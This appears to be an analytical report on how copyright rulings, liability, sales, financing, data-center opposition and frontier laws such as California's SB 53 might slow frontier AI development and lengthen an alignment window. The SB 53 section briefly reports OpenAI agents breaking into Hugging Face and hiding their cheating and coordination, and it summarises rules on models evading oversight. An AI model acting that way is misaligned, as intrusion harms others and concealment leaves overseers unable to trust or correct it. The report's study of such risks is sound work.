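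Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a jury could set damages, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026. Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), copyright owners gave up their claims about past copying but kept any claims about what Claude writes and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onward. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Because the case ended in a settlement, it sets no precedent for other developers (The Next Web, *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*).

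In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him. But he warned that "market dilution," in which a model produces so much competing writing that human authors lose sales, could defeat the defense in a better-prepared case. This theory would make even training on purchased books unlawful, so it threatens developers more than the ruling on pirated books does. It may be weaker against a model that a company uses only internally, since such a model puts no competing books on the market.

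The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with relevant passages from opinions. ROSS then trained its search engine on the memos.

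On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. It reasoned that ROSS had copied the headnotes to make a substitute for Westlaw and could have trained on the opinions, which are free to copy. The court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. If other courts accept that reasoning, a publisher could argue that unlicensed training deprived it of a license fee even if the model never competed with its books. Internal use would then be harder to defend than under Chhabria's theory.

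The Third Circuit expressly did not address generative AI, because ROSS's tool returned existing passages rather than writing new text. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to The National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. The consolidated generative AI lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court decided a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for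 songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as copying, and it ordered OpenAI to stop. The Munich ruling was open to appeal.

### What the settlement cost Anthropic

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement cost it about 110 days of sales at its August 2025 run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of over $5 billion. By May 2026, the company put its run-rate revenue at over $47 billion, which reduced the settlement to about 12 days of sales. The figure is also about 12 days based on actual sales, which were $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

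Anthropic could also pay in installments. AI Law Wiki lists two payments of $300 million and two of $450 million, the last due in September 2027. At Anthropic's sales rate in spring 2026, each of the larger payments is less than four days' revenue.

The damages could have been much larger. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully infringes. For the 482,460 books in the settlement, the maximum would have been $72 billion, more than 14 times Anthropic's annual sales when it settled. A jury might have awarded far less, but Anthropic could not have paid even a fifth of the maximum without raising a great deal of new money. The case therefore had a real chance of slowing its research. It didn't because the authors accepted a sum the company could afford, and because the company's sales then grew about ninefold in nine months.

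The settlement also did not make future training much more expensive. Alsup's ruling lets a company buy books and train on them. If every book on the list cost $30, buying them all would cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stop using pirated books but little reason to train less.

A duty to license every work would cost more. At the settlement's price of $3,000 per book, licensing a hypothetical five million books would cost $15 billion. That equals four or five months of Anthropic's spending on computing, which was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Ordinary licenses would probably be cheaper, because the settlement price includes compensation for piracy. A large developer might also pay once and reuse the books for each new model. Smaller companies would find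 the fees harder to afford. One small company, ROSS, shut down while Thomson Reuters was still suing it.

### Injunctions and the destruction of models

A court order against a model could slow frontier work in a way that affordable damages do not. An injunction might forbid a company from training on certain works or from using a model already trained on them. American copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. The Federal Trade Commission set some precedent outside copyright in 2021, when it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

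A court that can order the destruction only of infringing copies must first decide whether a model is one, and the Munich and London courts disagree on this. The Munich court's reasoning would support an order against the model itself, including one that a company had never released, but the London court's would not. Under Alsup's ruling, a court could order a company to destroy pirated files but would have no obvious reason to destroy a model, because training was not the offense.

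Even an order to destroy a model would cause only a limited delay. Most of the cost of a new model comes from the research before its final training run, and the company would keep what it learned. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. A developer ordered to destroy a similar model could repeat the run without the disputed works in three to five and a half months, or less if it had more chips by then. It might need more time to replace the missing data.

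Destroying a company's best model would also interrupt its AI-assisted alignment research, whereas an injunction against new training would not.

Judges may hesitate to issue either order when money would compensate the plaintiff, and the settlement's price of $3,000 per book makes it easier for a developer to argue that it would. The prospect of an injunction may still affect negotiations, because a company with billions invested in a model would probably pay a large settlement to keep it.

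### Product liability

Families have also sued chatbot makers over suicides and other harms. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before he killed himself. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. Parents in California have brought similar claims against OpenAI.

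These cases seem unlikely to affect a frontier developer's budget much. If OpenAI paid $10 million to each of 100 families, the total would be $1 billion. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, so the payments would equal roughly a week of that spending. A company's potential liability also grows with the number of people who use its chatbot. Large punitive awards, or insurers' refusal to cover chatbots, could have a greater effect by making companies withdraw products, in which case most of the cost would be lost sales.

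### Whether public hostility reduces sales

Frontier developers differ in how much they depend on the general public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI probably depends more on individual ChatGPT subscribers, but it filed its IPO prospectus confidentially, so outsiders have less reliable figures. A rule that kept teenagers off chatbots would therefore probably hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic.

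Public opinion has turned against AI, but so far people haven't bought less of it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that businesses and individuals who were customers in September 2025 were spending roughly nine times as much a year later, even after allowing for those who left. Some people feel they have little choice about using AI. Axios quotes a 20-year-old student who thinks she must learn to use it to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics.

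Price may threaten sales more than public anger does. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition.

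Suppose, though, that new rules removed a fifth of a company's consumer sales, and that consumers provided 60% of its revenue. The company would lose 12% of its revenue. If its sales were tripling every year, they would return to their old level in about six weeks:

ln(1 ÷ 0.88) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.116 years, or 42 days

The company would still earn 12% less than it would have without the rules, so it would reach each later level of sales six weeks late. A company growing more slowly, at 20% a year, would need more than eight months to recover the same loss.

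### From sales to computing power

Lost sales slow research only if they lead the company to buy less computing power for it. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their computing between research and serving customers. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates, based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. They exclude the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, and are partly estimates.

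| Company and period | Total spending on computing | Serving paying customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion (26%), including free users | $5 billion (74%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.02 billion (44%) | At least $1.20 billion (52%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion (27%) | At least $5.93 billion (66%) |

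Anthropic's spending on research computing has not risen in proportion to its revenue. In the first half of 2025, research computing alone cost slightly more than the company earned, and investors made up the difference. A year later, revenue had risen 14-fold and spending on research computing about fivefold, which brought it to about 36% of revenue. Customers were then paying enough to cover much of the research, so lost sales matter more than they did in 2025.

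A 12% fall in sales could reduce research by more than 12%. If Anthropic had lost 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, it would have taken in about $1.95 billion less. It would also have spent less on serving customers, marketing and partners' fees. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after those costs, so the net loss would have been about $1.3 billion, or 22% of its spending on research computing. It would have had to cut research by that much only if it cut nothing else and raised no money.

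OpenAI would probably lose less for each dollar of lost sales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users. When a company with costs like these loses a customer, it loses revenue but also avoids much of the cost of serving that customer, if it can use the chips for something else or stop paying for them.

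Anthropic would find it difficult to cut spending on capacity in the short run because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay for much of it whether or not it uses it. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Most of the effect of lost sales would therefore appear a year or more later, when half of a two-year alignment window could be over.

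These commitments also make Anthropic vulnerable to a long slowdown in sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Anthropic can pay only if sales keep growing quickly or investors cover the rest. A one-time loss of some customers would hardly matter, but if public hostility kept new customers away year after year, the company might be unable to pay for the chips it has ordered.

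### From computing power to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled what happens to time horizons when computing power grows more slowly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and new ideas may become harder to find. If the computing used for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic quality soon grows at a rate proportional to it. Both sources of progress then depend on the same thing, which gives a simple result:

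growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research and training compute

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The constant *c* combines the gain from more training compute with the gain from better algorithms. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use imply that *c* is about 0.9, so ten times as much computing power would make the time horizon nearly eight times as long.

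To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use much the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come mainly from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line, with a similar slope across families and benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within these groups, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their computing power. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

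They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which spending on computing grows more slowly after about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require happens at the slower pace.

The dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16-hour tasks by early 2026, and a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is only three or four doublings beyond that. With a doubling every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks around mid-2027. The proportional relationship could still hold even though the starting trend was too slow.

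The model's main assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck, is also in doubt. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result: if computing power grows half as fast but hiring continues as before, the growth rate of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research might change the result more, since METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A chip shortage might then slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. But these systems also run on chips, and their experiments need more chips, so a company can't replace computing power with AI labor indefinitely.

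In this model, a single loss of sales matters much less than slower growth. If spending on computing followed revenue exactly, the 12% loss above would delay each level of capability by six weeks and lengthen the alignment window by the same amount. If hostility instead slowed the growth of computing power from tripling each year to doubling, a 24-month window would last about 38 months. Backlash would have an effect of that size only if it continually drove customers away from AI companies or made investors unwilling to pay for expansion.

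### Whether investors fear the backlash

Investors pay for chips years before anyone knows how much the models will earn, so they might respond to rules Congress could pass later, even while sales are still growing. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). An investor who gave Sanders's plan a 5% chance of becoming law would expect to lose 2.5% of the shares' value to it. At a 40% chance, the expected loss would be 20%, and the company would have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount.

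Companies and banks have noticed the risk. SpaceX, which also develops AI, warned in the prospectus for its 2026 listing that disruption from AI could lead to restrictions or "societal concerns or unrest", as quoted in Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Gizmodo wrote that the prospectus did not seem to mention philosophical opposition to AI, but the passage Axios quoted comes close. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to warn its own investors. Lawyers put almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of real fear. Morgan Stanley strategists gave somewhat better evidence when they said public anger about AI was a key topic in their meetings with investors.

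But investors who worried about the backlash still supplied the money. SpaceX's listing in June raised $86 billion, more than any earlier listing. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It then filed for a listing that could raise up to $100 billion and value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

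A company's spending can grow and still fall short of what it intended, so its plans are more informative than the amount it raised. Anthropic's plans grew during the year the public turned against AI. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by the middle of 2026. It has since signed about $245 billion more, including leases. By the third quarter, its spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Any slowdown in research from fear of future rules was too small to show up in these figures.

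Most of this evidence predates the midterm elections, so it can't show how investors reacted to the new Congress. Investors also had reasons for caution unrelated to public anger. When OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, many of them doubted that AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending. Copyright lawsuits add to this uncertainty. Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence called them "a central risk to AI IPOs" because the possible cost is hard to estimate, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. A lawsuit could therefore raise a developer's cost of capital well before a court decides it.

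### Where freed capacity would go

If new rules drove away some customers, the chips that had served them would be free for other work. People who think backlash shortens the alignment window expect companies to use those chips for research. Anthropic could do this easily because it doesn't commit particular chips to particular work. It also has a strong motive, since by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its central plan is to automate research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

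Other customers might get the freed capacity first, though. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing power, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages. If a law barred teenagers from a chatbot, such a company could give the computing power they had used to businesses that were already waiting. It would lose little revenue, and the amount of research would stay about the same.

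A company without a waiting list could rent its spare chips to a competitor. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If one developer loses customers, another could therefore use the spare chips to speed up its own research.

Even if all the freed capacity went to research, the gain would be small. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. If 12% of that had moved to research, research computing would have grown by about 5%. With computing power growing fourfold a year, this would put the company about 12 days ahead. If it later had to cut research computing by 22% to make up for the lost income, it would fall about two months behind. On balance, losing customers would slow research unless investors covered the loss.

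If investors left instead, AI companies would probably move chips from research to serving paying customers. Anthropic earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on computing for customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. A company that could no longer raise money could therefore become profitable quickly by making this shift. Its products would become more widely available and its next models would take longer to arrive, which would help alignment researchers as long as they kept their share of the chips.

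## Opposition to data centers as a limit on computing power

Opposition to data centers appears to be the strongest exception to the argument that backlash does not affect frontier work, because companies need data centers to train models. Its effect depends on how much capacity opponents block and how quickly developers can replace it.

### Why people oppose them

Gallup first asked Americans about local data centers in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which Gallup published in May, reports that 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Fewer people, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to data centers may have grown since. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) cites polling in which support for a nearby data center fell from 43% to 21% in a year.

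In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, especially water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. This supports Yglesias's view that opponents care mainly about local impacts, which developers can often pay to reduce. Most of the candidates who won in November had campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

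### What towns and states have restricted

On 3 November, voters in 38 local jurisdictions across ten states considered at least 41 measures on data centers. The count is from the election website Ballotpedia, as reported in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures, with similar results.

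All 41 measures were local. No state held a statewide vote on a ban that day, though The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) could easily give the impression that ten did.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, in 18 communities, by the list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Eleven were bans:

- Hubbard, Granville and Upper Sandusky banned all data centers.
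- Urbana banned those that draw more than 7.5 megawatts of power.
- Trenton, Piqua, Conneaut, Pataskala, Sunbury, Defiance and Oregon (a city in Ohio) banned those above 25 megawatts.

Elsewhere in the state, Wilmington's voters reversed four zoning changes, and Grove City's voters gave themselves a say on large developments. A proposal to ban data centers above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, and its supporters are aiming for 2027.

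Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In November, at least eight towns voted on their own restrictions, mostly 180-day bans. Reports conflict on whether North Berwick passed a permanent ban. It passed with 78% of the vote according to O'Connor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, but failed by 1,698 votes to 738 according to Budion's *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*. The result probably matters little for computing power, because many of the Maine towns that propose moratoriums are unlikely to attract a large data center.

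State governments can affect much more capacity. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. For one year it will issue no environmental permits to data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Oregon's governor stopped environmental permits for new and expanded data centers in October, and Umatilla County, which has the state's largest concentration of data centers, sued to resume permitting, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026). Instead of pausing permits, Pennsylvania's governor required developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and win local approval before they can get a state permit, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

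Texas has more planned capacity than any other state. Governor Greg Abbott halted new connections to the state's grid on 3 August, pending an audit, and in September he also stopped state permits. The permit halt may have been partial, since Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026) cites a public-radio report that the agency kept issuing some. Permit reviews resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his election, but the pause on grid approvals continued, with the audit report due by 10 December.

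His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until legislators pass protections for residents. She can probably order the moratorium alone. But her plans to end the industry's tax breaks and give communities a say over new projects will probably need support from the Republican state Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

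### What counts of blocked projects overstate

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted 48 data-center projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (ABI Research, 2026) gives a figure of about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. These totals are evidence that opposition has spread, but they overstate the computing power lost to it.

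Tallies of blocked projects combine delays with refusals, so a $5 billion project that starts three months late counts as much as one that a town rejects for good. They can also count the same demand more than once. Nieboer expects developers to respond to opposition by pursuing more sites than they need. Suppose a company wants one data center and proposes it in five towns. If four refuse and the fifth accepts, the tally rises by four, although the company has lost only some time.

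Many announced data centers would never have opened even without opposition. Rystad Energy expects developers to complete 121 of the 300 gigawatts of data center capacity they have announced for 2027 to 2030. (A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 homes.) If the blocked projects are typical, about 60% of their capacity would not have arrived by 2030 anyway.

The grid queue in Texas is even more inflated. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that in August the state's grid operator was tracking more than 400 gigawatts of data-center projects awaiting a connection. A firm that tracks individual projects puts planned capacity in Texas at only 88.4 gigawatts.

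The counts also leave out developers who avoid hostile towns. Despite the opposition, US data-center capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, The National reports. That period includes the quarter in which opponents blocked or delayed ABI's $130 billion of projects.

### How much capacity the state pauses would delay

After the midterms, analysts published different figures for the capacity at risk, largely because they measured different things. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, added up all planned capacity in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has ordered or promised a pause. The Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* quotes an estimate of the capacity in Texas that Hinojosa's win immediately put at risk. Rystad Energy estimated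 how much capacity would actually be delayed.

| What the figure covers | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity in the nine states | 158.6 | Thomas |
| US capacity already under construction | 56.7 | Thomas |
| Texas capacity immediately exposed | About 13 | Arizona Daily Star |
| Capacity delayed if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 | About 3 | Rystad Energy |
| Capacity delayed if the pauses last another year | Over 10 | Rystad Energy |

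Rystad's estimates are much lower mainly because most moratoria affect only projects that still need approval, which make up 16% of the capacity it expects. If the pauses lasted the extra year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects developers to add about 49 gigawatts over 2029 and 2030, so the seven-gigawatt shortfall equals three or four months of building. Slow construction causes longer delays and will push more than 20 gigawatts, nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028, past the planned year.

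*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028 alone. Developers had not begun to build most of that capacity by November 2026. The paper calls a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction. If demand for data centers is as strong as it forecasts, a pause of a given length would hold back more capacity than Rystad's figures suggest.

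### Where developers can go instead

Some developers plan to avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. About half of the planned capacity in Texas will be powered on site, at least in part. This avoids a pause on grid connections, but a gas plant needs an air permit, which often comes from an office under the governor's control. Abbott temporarily banned air permits for data centers as well, and Rystad Energy concludes that developers in Texas can't avoid the restrictions by generating their own power.

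ABI Research expects the largest training clusters to go to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land, and to allied regions such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. Training is easier to move than the work of answering customers' requests, because no customer is waiting for a reply. ABI made this prediction while advertising a report, and its announcement gives no estimate of how much capacity will move. A developer that moves a project has to find new land and power, which can cause delays even when no capacity is permanently lost.

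Developers can also fight a refusal in court. The real-estate company Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June over a moratorium and zoning changes that made its proposed data center ineligible. It has offered to settle by paying the city $50 million if construction goes ahead. If the city keeps fighting, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). A small city may find that hard to risk, even if its residents oppose the project. By early November the council had put off its decision three times, and it was unclear how the new ban would affect the lawsuit.

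Many projects also have some protection because they began before the vote. State law often gives developers "vested rights" to finish a project under the rules that applied when it started. In Trenton, the property company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data center, ten times the size the city now allows, and says the vote does not affect it. A lawyer for the campaign says Prologis has done only site work and may not have secured vested rights. WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* reports that Ohio courts have not settled when a project this large acquires them.

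The Trenton vote stopped a large project. The city had intended to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). That is a third of the capacity Rystad expects a Texas pause to delay until September 2027. But the ban applies only within city limits, so Amazon can look for land elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports that a town councilman in Harwood warned that the developer might respond to new restrictions by removing its site from the town. The town would then have lost the tax revenue and still had the data center next door.

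### Whether companies would cut research or service first

If developers can't replace the missing capacity, AI companies have to decide who goes without it. The local bans affect the sites best suited to training more than those that could serve customers. National Law Review notes that limits of 20 to 25 megawatts allow conventional data centers but exclude the giant campuses. A company could still answer customers' questions from many small buildings, but a large training run needs many chips working closely together. A limit that voters chose because of electricity bills can therefore resemble a rule aimed at frontier development.

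However, companies can move work between sites, so the type of data center they lose doesn't determine which work they cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 66% of its computing power for research and 27% for customers. If a company with that split got 10% less capacity than it planned, it could protect its customers by cutting research computing by about 15%, or protect research by cutting customer capacity by about 37%. At Anthropic's prices, the cut to customer capacity would have reduced sales by about $6 billion over six months.

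This gives companies a strong financial reason to cut research first. But in 2026 Anthropic already had more demand than it could meet and still used most of its computing power for research, which suggests that a company with plenty of money will let customers wait. Such a company could also raise prices and serve fewer requests without losing much revenue. A company short of chips may therefore protect research better than one short of cash, which needs customers' payments immediately.

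If the whole loss of computing power came out of research, the effect would be modest. With computing power growing fourfold a year, a company with 15% less for research would be about six weeks behind its plan.

### How long a refused permit takes to affect training

Even a large loss of capacity would take time to slow frontier development. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 across the 20 leading states was already under construction by November 2026. States that refuse permits at the end of 2026 therefore mostly affect data centers due in 2028 or later.

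Suppose one of these would have opened in April 2028, and a company would have used it for a four-month training run. The refusal would then deprive the company of a model it would have finished in August 2028. The alignment window in the earlier illustration opened by mid-2026 and lasts 24 months, so it would have closed by then. The refusal would probably affect the company somewhat sooner, because it plans its experiments around the capacity it expects to have, but most of the effect would still come after the window closed.

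If time horizons instead doubled every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, the window would last until about the end of 2029. A refusal in 2026 could then affect training for more than a year of that window. Local opposition therefore helps alignment researchers most if AI progress is already fairly slow.

Opponents could have a faster effect by stopping data centers that are nearly ready. They might persuade a state to withhold a grid connection or an air permit, or a court might decide that a project under construction had no vested rights. Nieboer estimates that leaving a data center idle for a year after the chips arrive costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt. For a site the size of the one in Trenton, that would be $2.1 billion to $3.7 billion. A developer facing that loss would probably offer large concessions, and a state whose main demand was lower electricity bills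 might well accept them.

Without action against nearly finished sites, a slowdown would occur within the window only if many states paused for well over a year and the window were longer than the illustration assumes. Developers would also have to fail to move enough of their projects, and companies would have to absorb some of the loss by cutting research. Some of these conditions could be met. The nine states that Thomas lists hold 41% of planned capacity, and Hinojosa's moratorium could continue if the Texas legislature fails to agree on new rules before its session ends on 31 May. But the new governors have promised temporary pauses, and Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

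### Whether scarcity favors the leading laboratories

A shortage of data centers would affect some AI companies more than others. From January 2027, Virginia will require large new electricity customers to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Rystad reports that similar rules already apply in states with more than half of planned capacity. Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand in October, could afford that collateral, but a small developer hoping to find tenants later might not be able to.

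Companies with finished or fully approved data centers may benefit. National Law Review points out that they face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Share prices offer weak evidence of this. On the day after the election, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and depends on new construction, fell by more than 5%, while Meta, Amazon and Alphabet rose. But the whole Nasdaq index had fallen more than 5% by the middle of the following day, according to Freedom Bunker.

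The leading laboratories could therefore keep growing through a mild shortage by outbidding everyone else. Paying more for each chip they rented would slow them a little, but smaller companies that were not training frontier models would account for much of the lost computing power, so the frontier would advance at nearly the same pace.

Alignment researchers outside the large companies would be among those losing access. Universities and nonprofits would have to pay more to run experiments and would have hardly any more time to run them. A severe shortage would limit the leading laboratories too, because they can't outbid others for data centers that nobody has built. They account for much of the growth in demand, so if total capacity stopped growing for a year or more, they would soon run out of smaller customers to displace.

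## Laws and bills aimed at frontier developers

Limits on data centers affect training only by making computing power scarcer, but legislators can also regulate developers directly. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier laws, the European Union had begun to enforce duties on makers of general-purpose models, and members of Congress had proposed everything from safety audits to a halt in development. Some laws do cover training or internal use, so it is false to say that law leaves frontier work untouched in that sense. It is much more defensible to say that no enacted American law can stop either activity.

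### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers can begin training without permission, but large ones must publish and follow a framework that explains how they check whether their models could cause a catastrophe and how they reduce that risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

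The law requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so that category would not have covered them. The agents did try to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That might have fallen under another category, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater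 risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 could delay frontier work only through a company's own promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks a promise in its framework, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). If a company had promised to stop training when a model reached a certain level of danger, the state could fine it for continuing. But $1 million would have paid for only about 45 minutes of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026. The company could also rewrite the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

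Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. To answer opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. Culpepper's theory predicts changes like these.

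SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. Except for training and testing, it would have barred a developer from using a model, even internally, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The other laws on the books

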